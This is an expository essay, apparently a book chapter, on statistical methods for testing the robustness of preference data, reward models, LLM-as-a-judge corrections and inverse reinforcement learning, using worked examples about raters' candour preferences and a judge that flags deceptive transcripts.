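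Length is the obvious candidate in the candour example, and we can compare it with existing measurements. In 2024, researchers at Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models, estimated how much style affected the votes. An answer whose length advantage was one standard deviation had about 28 per cent higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 56 per cent. Lists, headings and bold type each raised the odds by only 2 or 3 per cent.

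If the candid answer is the longer one in two thirds of pairs, the longer answer would have to win 71 per cent of the time to reach the tipping point. At the Arena's rate of 56 per cent, length would give the candid answers a win rate of only 52 per cent. Reaching 71 per cent would require a typical length gap of about three and a half standard deviations, so length alone probably does not explain the result. This assumes that the company's raters care about length as much as the Arena's visitors did. The Arena estimate could also be confounded, since longer answers may be more complete.

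In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a wider range of features, but on reward models rather than raters. They used versions of a publicly available reward model from before and after its training on 160,800 comparisons from the Anthropic data set. They had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for two wanted features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 others that they call "spoilers", including eloquence and positive tone. They then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the score.

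Training raised the points added by harmlessness, the wanted feature, from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered those added by eloquence, the spoiler, from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.81 points still gives an answer a 69 per cent chance of being preferred. Suppose the company's raters valued eloquence that much, and exactly one answer in each pair was eloquent. Eloquence alone would then reach the tipping point if the eloquent answer was also the candid one in 69 per cent of pairs. That seems quite possible, so eloquence is a more serious threat to the candour result than length.

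In 26 per cent of pairs, the trained model scored the response the human had rejected higher, including 8 per cent that it had ranked correctly before training. Some of these may be errors in the human labels. Where GPT-4 Turbo favoured one response, it agreed with the human in 86 per cent of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but in only 34 per cent of those it got wrong both times. GPT-4 Turbo favoured neither response in 73 per cent of all pairs. Revel and colleagues also warn that some of GPT-4 Turbo's feature labels may be unstable, because other language models labelled the same texts differently.

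### Rewriting one feature at a time

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by changing a feature deliberately. For example, a developer can make an answer more eloquent and compare the scores of the two versions. The topic and the user are the same for both, so neither can explain a difference in score, even if nobody recorded them. This is close to a randomised experiment, because the developer decides which version is eloquent.

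Revel and colleagues tried this on a random 1 per cent of the pairs. They had a small language model, Mistral 7B, rewrite the responses in a different style with the same meaning, then kept only the pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly fell from 74 to 71 per cent. Only changes in positive tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds that a correct ranking would become wrong rose by 13 per cent when the preferred response became less positive, and by 12 per cent when the rejected response became more positive.

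The rewriting model can also make unrequested changes. A more positive version may be vaguer or leave out a criticism, and a longer version must either repeat itself or add something new. Revel and colleagues checked that the meaning stayed similar, but a similarity score can miss a single deleted warning. Even a rewrite that leaves the chosen feature unchanged may affect the answer's score, because it introduces the rewriting model's typical phrasing. In 2024 David Reber and colleagues proposed rewriting each answer twice, once to change the feature and once to change it back, then comparing the two rewritten versions. Both versions then have that typical phrasing, though the method cannot remove side effects that come with the feature itself.

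Rewriting also measures only the preferences of the person or model that scores the new versions. A reward model can score thousands of them cheaply, but the company has to show the rewritten answers to people to learn whether its raters chose answers for their candour or their eloquence.

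## Allowing for wrong labels and biased automated judges

The claim that most raters prefer candour depends on the labels recording what raters really prefer. But a rater may click the wrong button or choose without reading, and an automated judge may misread a transcript. Epidemiologists face the same problem with medical tests, which miss some people who have a disease and flag some who don't. They use quantitative bias analysis to work out how far such errors could move a result.

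### Correcting a count for misses and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose a company has an automated judge read an assistant's transcripts and flag those in which the assistant deceived a user. Some flags are correct and the rest are false alarms:

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

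Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator has to be positive, which means that the judge flags deceptive transcripts more often than harmless ones.

Suppose the judge flags 5 per cent of transcripts. The company thinks the judge's sensitivity is between 60 and 90 per cent and its specificity between 97 and 99 per cent. The table shows the true rate at each extreme.

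| | Specificity 97% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 60% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Sensitivity 90% | 2.3% | 4.5% |

The true rate therefore lies between 2.3 and 6.8 per cent, and judging more transcripts would not narrow this range. A two-point change in specificity roughly doubles the estimate, while a 30-point change in sensitivity alters it by only about half. Specificity matters so much because almost all transcripts are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false flags. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts are deceptive, a judge with 90 per cent sensitivity and 97 per cent specificity flags 90 of them and 297 harmless ones. If only 10 are deceptive, it flags 9 of them and about 300 harmless ones, so a tenfold drop in deception reduces the total number of flags only from 387 to 309.

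The company can also calculate the tipping point for a claim, such as that fewer than 5 per cent of transcripts are deceptive. If the judge's specificity is 97 per cent, the claim holds as long as the judge's sensitivity is above 43 per cent. If the specificity is 99 per cent, the sensitivity must be above 81 per cent. A more specific judge makes the claim harder to defend because fewer of its flags are false alarms.

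### Measuring the judge's errors

The company can estimate both error rates by having people label some of the transcripts that the judge has read. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses these estimates in the Rogan-Gladen formula. Its confidence interval accounts for random variation in both the judged and the human-labelled samples, so it stays wide if people have labelled few transcripts, even when the judge has read millions.

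A test of the correction method used votes from Chatbot Arena and treated the human votes as the truth. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers, and its errors were estimated from a random tenth of the votes. The uncorrected win rates from its judgements were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95 per cent intervals contained the human win rate at least 95 per cent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

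Using the human labels directly can give a more precise estimate than using them to correct a judge. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true rate is 50 per cent, the formulas of Lee and colleagues imply that the judge must be right more than 85 per cent of the time for correction to be more precise, even with unlimited judged transcripts. For a true rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is about 96 per cent. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

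Some human labels are necessary in any case. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, used language models to label texts for studies in finance and political economy. Changing the model or the wording of the prompt changed the size of the estimated effects and sometimes their sign. Without human labels, there was no way to tell which estimate was right.

The Rogan-Gladen correction allows the true rate to differ between the human-labelled sample and the new data, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative, doesn't allow this. It subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled sample from the judge's average on the new data, but the average error depends on the true rate. A judge with 90 per cent sensitivity and 70 per cent specificity overstates a true rate of 25 per cent by 20 points and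 a true rate of 50 per cent by 10 points.

### When the judge reads two systems differently

Sensitivity and specificity may also depend on which assistant's answers the judge reads. Suppose two assistants each deceive users in 5 per cent of transcripts, and the judge catches 80 per cent of these cases for both. Its specificity is 99 per cent for the first assistant and 97 per cent for the second, perhaps because the second has an evasive style. If the company measures the judge's errors on the first assistant and uses them to correct the results for both, it estimates deception rates of 5 per cent for the first and 7.4 per cent for the second.

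Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case in real data. Two judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known correct answers. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by the denominator of the correction (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. In biology, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

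| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction, errors measured once for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, errors measured for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Refined prediction-powered inference, for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the comparison much worse than no correction, and its interval clearly excluded the true value. The correction divides any mismatch between the two models' error rates by the judge's quality score, so a low score magnifies the mismatch. The refined version of prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels for each model and gives a poor judge little weight. It identified the better model but overestimated its lead.

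Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each model and reporting the difference. Even when that difference is small, a correction shared between the models can mislead. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference included zero and the two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction with Mistral Large put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A company that compares two versions of its assistant should therefore have people label transcripts from both, although this uses up much of the saving from an automated judge.

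### Asking one judge ten times

A cheaper method is to run the judge on each transcript several times and measure how often its verdicts disagree. If its mistakes were independent, these disagreements could be used to estimate its error rates without any human labels. Statisticians have long used latent class models to estimate raters' error rates in this way.

Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested the independence assumption with seven openly available models. Each model judged ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question matched the reference answer. The models mostly repeated their mistakes. The number of independent ratings that a set of repeated ratings is worth is

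ratings / (1 + (ratings − 1) × correlation)

where the correlation is between two ratings of the same answer. For the largest model it was about 0.72, so ten ratings were worth 1.34 independent ones, and no number of ratings would be worth more than 1.39. On the data set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten ratings were never worth more than 1.81.

A latent class model that assumes independence treats this correlation as evidence of accuracy. Zhang and Martinez fitted one in 42 combinations of model, prompt and data set. Its 95 per cent intervals for the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers missed the true rate in all 42. On the balanced data set, adding a parameter for the correlation made the intervals about twelve times wider, and they then contained the true rate in 19 of 21 cases. But in simulations with a correlation of 0.9, even this version badly underestimated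 the error rates. It also can't detect a judge that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, because without labels such a judge looks like a good one with the verdicts reversed.

### Agreement among different judges

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* shows that agreement among several different models is not enough to establish that their labels are correct. Suppose three judges label 1,000 texts, and all three flag the same 400 as toxic. If they flag texts because they contain swear words, and swearing is equally common in toxic and harmless texts, their votes carry no information about toxicity. The true rate could then be anything, even though all three judges put it at 40 per cent.

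If the judges' errors can depend on each other in any way, the identified set for the true rate is therefore 0 to 100 per cent. More judges or more texts would not narrow it. Assuming that toxic texts receive at least as many flags on average as harmless ones doesn't help either, because the two averages could still be equal. Shared errors are a realistic worry, since language models learn from overlapping data and sometimes from each other's output.

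Human checks restore the missing information. If they show that a judge's sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity at least *b*, then

(flagged share + *b* − 1) / *b* ≤ true rate ≤ flagged share / *a*

For the deception judge, minimums of 60 and 97 per cent give a true rate between 2.1 and 8.3 per cent. This is slightly wider than the earlier range of 2.3 to 6.8 per cent, because setting only minimums allows for a judge more accurate than the company thought possible.

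Human checks can also target texts that received a particular pattern of votes from the judges. If 20 per cent of texts are flagged by all three judges, and at least 90 per cent of those are toxic, then at least 18 per cent of all texts are toxic, even if none of the rest are. The analyst has to choose the patterns before seeing the main results or allow for having searched through many.

It matters which judges agree, because some are much better than others. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* illustrates this with 1,000 texts, 65 per cent of which experts considered toxic. GPT-4 caught 80 per cent of the toxic texts and Claude-2 only 35 per cent, at about the same specificity. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo flagged 25 per cent of the texts as toxic, and only GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 flagged another 1 per cent. A vote count records both patterns as two votes out of three. With the judges'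 separate votes, the true toxicity rate must lie between 49.7 and 70.7 per cent. With only the number of votes for each text, the range is 34.8 to 73.1 per cent, nearly twice as wide. For a larger set of 28,194 texts, only the counts were available, and they were consistent with every text being toxic.

The narrower range comes entirely from GPT-4. The other two judges did not narrow it further, and neither did a calculation that used the full pattern of votes. In this example, knowing how each judge voted helped only by making it possible to rely on the best one. To learn more from the vote patterns, people would have had to check how often each pattern was right.

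Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, try to limit a judge's bias without human labels. They reformat answers without changing their meaning and measure how far the judge's scores move. They then compress the scores and add random noise, so that a similar change is unlikely to move them by more than a chosen amount. This guarantee covers only the biases they measure and others with no larger effect. It also covers the stability of the scores but not their accuracy, so a judge that preferred flattery in every format would still satisfy it.

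### Unreliable human labels

These corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people contradict themselves too. Ghafouri and colleagues found such contradictions in two public data sets. In one, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words, and in 17 per cent of cases the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. In PRISM, the other data set, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

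Ghafouri and colleagues measured each rater's consistency by comparing how much their ratings varied within a topic, such as self-harm, with how much they varied within random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6 per cent of requests. In simulated panels of five, reported in an appendix, 17 verdicts changed when all the raters were consistent and 11 when all were inconsistent. Some of these changes were probably on requests where opinion is evenly split, so almost any change of panel could change the majority verdict.

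The measure can also make a careful rater look inconsistent, because someone who distinguishes mild from severe requests within a topic will give varied ratings. We therefore can't conclude that the stricter raters were right, or that removing the others would improve a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would help. But their results make it doubtful that rating errors cancel out in a large sample, because the less consistent raters were also more lenient.

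One suggested way to estimate raters' error rate is to repeat 5 to 8 per cent of items, with at least 20 other items in between. If mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions, the share of changed answers gives the error rate. For example, an error rate of 10 per cent would make 18 per cent of repeated choices differ (2 × 10% × 90%). Asking raters to confirm their recorded choices may be less useful. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 91 per cent of secretly swapped preferences between texts went unnoticed.

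### Bounds when some labels are wrong

Companies often know only a rough upper limit on the share of labels that are wrong. In 1995 Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski derived bounds for this situation. If at most a share *m* of the labels are wrong, in any direction, the true share is within *m* of the recorded share. In the candour example, 480 of the 800 raters who answered, or 60 per cent, chose the candid answer. If up to 10 per cent of these labels are wrong, support for candour among those raters is between 50 and 70 per cent.

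Horowitz and Manski's bounds are narrower if the raters with wrong labels have, on average, the same true preferences as the others. The 720 correct labels then represent everybody. Between 400 and 480 of them favour candour, so support is between 56 and 67 per cent. If mistakes are also equally likely in both directions, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives exactly 62.5 per cent, higher than the recorded 60. The same number of wrong labels can therefore mean that there is no majority or that it is larger than recorded, depending on who makes the mistakes.

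### Relaxing two assumptions at once

The candour claim also depends on the 200 raters who skipped, and the two problems can add up. Suppose that a share *m* of the 800 answers wrongly favour candour. Only 480 − 800*m* of those raters then really prefer it. For a majority of all 1,000 raters, more than 500 have to prefer candour, so the share of skippers who prefer it must be greater than

(500 − 480 + 800*m*) / 200 = 0.1 + 4*m*

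| Answers wrongly recorded as favouring candour | Support needed among raters who skipped |
|---|---|
| 0% | more than 10% |
| 5% | more than 30% |
| 10% | more than 50% |
| 15% | more than 70% |
| 22.5% | more than 100%, which is impossible |

Masten and Poirier call such a line a breakdown frontier. It extends the tipping point to two assumptions and shows how much stronger one must be as the other is relaxed. Each extra 1 per cent of wrong answers requires another 4 points of support among the raters who skipped, because four times as many raters answered as skipped.

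Before opening its data, the company allowed for a 30-point difference between raters who answered and raters who skipped, and for 10 per cent of labels being wrong. If only 30 per cent of the raters who skipped prefer candour and every label is right, 54 per cent of all raters still prefer it. If 10 per cent of the labels are also wrong, the figure falls to 46 per cent. Testing the assumptions one at a time, as drug regulators prefer, shows which one causes a change, but it can miss a combination that overturns the result.

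The frontier is itself an estimate. At the lower end of the 95 per cent interval calculated earlier, the share of all raters who chose the candid answer is 44.9 per cent rather than 48 per cent. The raters who skipped would then need to support candour by about 26 per cent, even with no wrong labels.

In the Ugandan study, Masten and Poirier used a frontier to examine how many men benefited from avoiding abduction. This requires assuming that abduction was random and that a man's place in the wage ranking would have been the same whether or not he was abducted. Some fairly strong claims held under large departures from the wage-ranking assumption but not under large departures from random abduction. Better evidence about how the rebels chose their victims would therefore be more useful than evidence about wage rankings.

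The company can use its frontier in the same way to decide what to check next. In the follow-up described earlier, 120 of the 200 raters who had skipped agreed to answer, and 54 of them chose candour. Even if the remaining 80 all prefer flattery, candour still has 534 recorded supporters. It keeps its majority as long as fewer than 34 of these 534 labels are wrong, so the next step is to recheck a random sample of them.

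## Relaxing the model of how people choose

The candour claim concerns a single pair of answers, so the company can check it by counting choices. A reward model also has to score answers that nobody compared. This requires a formula linking choices to scores, and that formula can be wrong even if every label is correct.

### What two comparisons imply about a third

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 90 per cent of the time, and B to C 90 per cent of the time. Nobody has compared A with C. The prediction for that pair depends on what the developer assumes about the raters:

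| Assumption | Share who would prefer A to C |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% |
| Every rater has a consistent ranking of the three answers | 80 to 100% |
| Choices depend on gaps between shared scores, through some rising curve | More than 90% |
| The curve comes from the normal distribution | 99.5% |
| The curve is logistic (the Bradley-Terry model) | 98.8% |

Out of 100 raters with consistent rankings, 10 prefer B to A and 10 prefer C to B. Anyone who prefers C to A must belong to at least one of these groups, so at most 20 raters do, and at least 80 per cent prefer A to C. If all raters share one set of scores, the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so A must beat C more often than it beats B. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies the odds, 9 to 1 times 9 to 1, which gives odds of 81 to 1 that A beats C.

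The assumptions matter more when preferences are weaker. In the first example, the candid answer beat the flattering one in 70 per cent of comparisons, and the flattering answer beat the evasive one equally often. The Bradley-Terry model predicted that the candid answer would beat the evasive one 84 per cent of the time. If we assume only that people rank the answers consistently, the candid answer is guaranteed to win just 40 per cent of the time, less than half.

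Raters' preferences can also be inconsistent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that preferences become circular when different qualities dominate different comparisons. For example, a rater might choose A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its tone and C over A for its brevity. The developer can ask raters about any one pair, but 1,000 answers form 499,500 pairs, which is too many to ask about.

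### Near-certain preferences

The Bradley-Terry model is especially fragile when preferences are close to unanimous. If A and C each beat B 99 per cent of the time, the model predicts an even contest between A and C. If C's figure rises to 99.9 per cent, its odds against B rise from 99:1 to 999:1. C's estimated strength is then about ten times A's, and A's predicted share against C falls to 9 per cent. In 1,000 comparisons with B, C needs only nine more votes to produce this change.

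Wrong labels have a similar effect. If the true figures are 99 and 99.9 per cent but raters click the wrong button 1 per cent of the time, the recorded figures are 98.0 and 98.9 per cent. The model then gives A a 35 per cent chance of being preferred to C, instead of 9 per cent.

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) proves that the problem arises with any smooth curve that turns score gaps into probabilities, not only the logistic curve. Any such curve must flatten out near 0 and 100 per cent, so a tiny change in probability there corresponds to a large change in score. In the example, each change of a tenth of a point in C's figure near 99 per cent moves the prediction for A against C by about 2.5 points. If both figures were near 60 per cent, the same change would move the prediction by only about a tenth of a point.

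Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for this instability in a trained language model. They used direct preference optimisation to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In one group of data sets, 99 per cent of the relevant examples preferred dogs to cats, the share preferring cats to birds varied from 0 to 100 per cent, and no example compared dogs with birds. The trained models' preferences on a pair missing from the data could swing from nearly 0 to nearly 100 per cent after comparatively small changes in the data. But the formula is only a rough guide to what a trained system will do, because some of the large swings occurred where it did not predict them. The preferences about animals that the model already had may explain this.

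Near-unanimous preferences are probably common in safety data, since almost every rater will reject instructions for making a bomb. Xu and Kankanhalli see a trade-off between representing such preferences accurately and keeping the model's other predictions stable. They suggest that accuracy may matter more for a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow area, while stability may matter more for a general-purpose model. Asking raters to rank three or more answers at a time reduces the instability, though these rankings cost more to collect.

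### What the scores mean when raters disagree

When raters disagree, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores behave like a Borda count, which is why the flattering answer could outscore a candid answer that most raters preferred. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) establishes this result and also shows that the count gives extreme preferences too little weight. A Borda count adds up wins, and an answer can at most beat every alternative, however badly somebody needs it.

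Their example involves students asking about financial aid, a minority of whom have low incomes and care a great deal about Pell Grants, which the US government gives to poorer students. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mentioning the grants adds 10 points to an answer's value for a quarter of students and subtracts 1 point for the rest because they have more to read. The average student gains 1.75 points. But if each student picks the better answer, the one that mentions the grants loses by 75 to 25, and the reward model scores it 1.1 points lower.

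The scores also depend on which alternatives the developer included. In the earlier example with 100 raters and three answers, the flattering answer led the candid one by 0.3 points. Without the evasive answer, the candid one would lead by 0.41, even though no rater has changed their mind about either. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of outputs, and it changes as developers collect data. Each new version of the system can therefore change what the scores mean.

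Collecting more comparisons doesn't necessarily reveal the disagreement among raters. If raters split evenly between two answers, they might all be indifferent, or half might strongly prefer each answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of rater types, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

### Ranking systems without the formula

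A developer who only wants to rank a few systems can avoid the formula. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen et al.) does this by defining the target directly in terms of how often raters prefer each system on each prompt. The target might be each system's average win rate, or the share of time a rater would spend with each system if they kept switching to ones they preferred. It can also be the set of Bradley-Terry scores that comes closest to the real preferences, even if no set fits them exactly.

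Suppose A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 90 per cent and A beats C 80 per cent. No set of scores reproduces all three figures. The closest scores, measured by squared error in the log-odds, put A ahead of B by 1.19 points and ahead of C by 2.39. These scores get the order right, but they imply that A beats B 77 per cent of the time instead of 90, and beats C 92 per cent of the time instead of 80.

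The method first uses machine learning to predict the preference probabilities for every prompt and pair of systems. It then uses the votes to correct the predictions, giving more weight to votes on pairs that raters seldom saw. In simulations with 1,000 prompts, the correction more than halved the error in the average win rates. With the correction, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true values 94 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent without it.

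Another simulation moved the preferences gradually away from the Bradley-Terry model. When the model held, the most accurate version of the method was the one that assumed it, so dropping the assumption loses some precision. The version that looked only for the closest-fitting scores did better when the model failed. On 32,980 prompts from Chatbot Arena, the three definitions of the target gave broadly similar rankings of 20 language models, though the Bradley-Terry ranking differed most from the website's earlier one.

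The method requires that raters have some chance of seeing every pair. It also assumes that missing votes resemble the recorded ones for the same kind of prompt. Frauen and co-authors suggest using partial identification to relax this second assumption.

### Letting the distribution of tastes vary

In the first table, consistent rankings guarantee that A beats C at least 80 per cent of the time, while the Bradley-Terry model predicts 98.8 per cent. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019), by the economists Timothy Christensen and Benjamin Connault, develops a method that can handle assumptions between such extremes.

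Another way to write the choice model is to treat each rater's liking for an answer as a shared score plus a random amount of personal taste, and to assume the rater picks the answer they like more. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a reward model with random scores. Economists use models like this to predict choices nobody has made yet, such as how shoppers would respond to a new price, and they usually pick the distribution because it makes the mathematics easy.

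Christensen and Connault allow any distribution within a set distance of the assumed one, as long as it still reproduces the observed choices. They then find the lowest and highest values the conclusion can take. A common measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities under the two distributions and is zero when they are identical. The search is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably.

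The table illustrates this idea with the three answers and is not a published result. It keeps the fitted scores fixed, whereas the full method also lets them vary and so gives wider ranges.

| Divergence allowed from the Bradley-Terry model | Lowest share who would prefer A to C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% |
| 0.04 | 95% |
| 0.17 | 90% |
| 0.67 or more | 80% |

A divergence of 0.17 is hard to interpret by itself, but the developer can look at the tastes that produce it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 1 per cent of raters put C first. In the worst case at a divergence of 0.17, about 8 per cent do. A developer who thinks 8 per cent is plausible should not claim that A would win more than 90 per cent of the time.

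Simple slopes, such as those that Andrews and colleagues recommend, are local methods. Christensen and Connault note that such methods typically deal with errors that shrink as the sample grows, which does not seem appropriate when the doubt is about a distribution that cannot be tested with the data.

The method suits a comparison of a few systems, where the model has one score for each and the conclusion is a single number. It is much harder to apply to a reward model, because the scores come from a neural network with very many parameters, and the search for the worst case would have to consider other networks that fit the data equally well. A practical compromise would be to group answers into a few types, fit a small choice model to those types, and calculate how far people's tastes would have to depart from that model before two types swapped ranks. But this would test the small model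 rather than the reward model.

### Why behaviour does not fix a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning has similar but harder problems, because nobody has asked the person to compare anything. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes the problem that several rewards can explain the same behaviour from the problem that the assumed link between reward and behaviour is never exactly right.

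Some of the ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't affect which course of action is best. For example, we could double every reward, or give the commuter a bonus for reaching the bridge and take it back, adjusted for the delay, at the office. If people choose by the standard noisy formulas, their behaviour rules out all changes to the rewards except these harmless ones. But if the commuter always takes the best road, we can infer much less. Someone who drives along the river every day might prefer that road by 1 point or by 100, and their choices give no evidence of how they would rank two roads they never use.

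An extra assumption can remove the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects the machine-learning methods with older ones from econometrics, describes one such assumption, that a known way of acting has an expected reward of zero in every situation. The developer might assume that staying at home is worth nothing to the commuter, but a record of journeys can't confirm this.

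All this takes the link between wants and actions as given. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann considered whether an algorithm could learn both people's wants and that link from the same behaviour. A commuter who takes the river road may like it and choose well, hate it and reliably choose the worst option, or want nothing at all and follow a habit. All three explanations fit the observed behaviour perfectly.

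Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do in such cases, doesn't work here. "Always does the opposite of what they want" is about as simple as "always does what they want", and both are simpler than a realistic account of somebody with ordinary human biases. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simplicity never eliminates degenerate explanations like these. Simplicity therefore can't be the only guide, but their result still allows for using other knowledge, such as the fact that people rarely enjoy traffic jams.

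Preference labels are similarly ambiguous, because raters' attention and defaults can explain the same choices that their preferences would. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* adds that neither a larger reward model nor a statistical prior over rewards would remove this ambiguity.

Some recent work tries to use additional data to learn how people's behaviour relates to what they want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains on a separate set of demonstrations, and assumes that the people who gave them behave the same way as those whose wants the developer is trying to infer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's behaviour stays the same over time, so a beginner's early mistakes need not count as preferences.

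### Is a nearly correct model of people good enough?

Two research teams asked whether a small error in the model of behaviour leads to only a small error in the reward, and came to very different conclusions.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, describe the reward by a few numerical parameters and measure the error by the squared distance between the inferred and the true parameters. They prove that when actions can vary continuously, real behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still produce an error of more than half the largest possible one. The proof changes the person's behaviour only in a tiny region around each recorded action. In their example, a person with one particular reward overestimates the value of a very narrow range of actions by a huge factor, and the only recorded action falls in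 that range. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

Their good news requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Plotted against the reward's parameters, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, by at least some amount *c*. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding can never make them switch to vanilla. When both the real and the assumed behaviour meet this condition,

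average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / *c*) × divergence between real and assumed behaviour

where the divergence is again Kullback-Leibler, averaged over the situations that the person encounters.

For example, suppose the true gap between two answers is 0.85 points, for which the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 70 per cent win rate, but people choose the better answer 75 per cent of the time. The divergence is 0.006. If no gap can exceed 2 points, *c* is 0.105 and the squared error is at most 0.12, so the error is at most 0.34 points. The actual error is 0.25 points, because a 75 per cent win rate corresponds to a gap of 1.10 points under the model. If gaps of up to 4 points are possible, *c* falls to 0.018 and the bound on the error rises to 0.84 points. The guarantee weakens because the curve is flatter at large gaps, which is also why near-certain preferences are fragile.

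Hong and colleagues tested the prediction in small grid worlds, where simulated people were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and in a game about landing a spacecraft. They recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash, and trained a model to imitate them. As the assumed behaviour got closer to this model's, the inferred reward improved steadily. But each experiment inferred only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so they provide little evidence about rewards as complicated as human values.

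In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) allow almost any reward. They call a model of behaviour robust to a given mistake if the reward inferred from the mistaken model is always within a set distance of the true one. They don't use the ordinary measure of distance because it can mislead. Multiplying a reward by ten moves it far from the original without changing the decisions it leads to, and a tiny reward is close to its negative even though the two lead to opposite decisions.

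Their measure, STARC, removes the parts of each reward that cannot affect decisions, scales what remains to the same size, and takes half the distance between the results. It is 0 if two rewards rank all courses of action identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The distance to a reward that treats all courses of action as equally good is 0.5. Skalse and Abate describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly unrelated, although by their formula two completely unrelated rewards would be 0.71 apart.

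On this measure, no continuous model of behaviour, including the standard noisy formulas, is robust to every small change in behaviour. Someone who prefers A to B by 0.01 points chooses A 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses A 49.75 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point in behaviour is enough to confuse the two, even though their rewards are a distance of 1 apart. Considering only large rewards doesn't help, because a large reward can still have only a tiny effect on decisions.

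This theorem shows that no guarantee covers every possible reward, but some data sets may still be robust. In the candour example, the 60–40 split would have to move by 10 points before the preference reversed.

More surprisingly, Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, can put the inferred reward about 0.5 or more from the truth. The discount rate is the number, usually just below 1, by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step a person has to wait for it. Suppose we change a reward by adding 90 points for reaching a halfway stop and subtracting 100 points one step later. At a discount rate of 0.9, the changes cancel (90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0) and the person behaves exactly as before. At 0.89, the stop becomes 1 point more attractive, or 100 points more attractive if the changes are 9,000 and 10,000 points. So behaviour that fits the original and changed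 rewards equally well at one rate may reflect opposite wants at the other. Estimates of people's real discount rates vary widely, so some error is certain.

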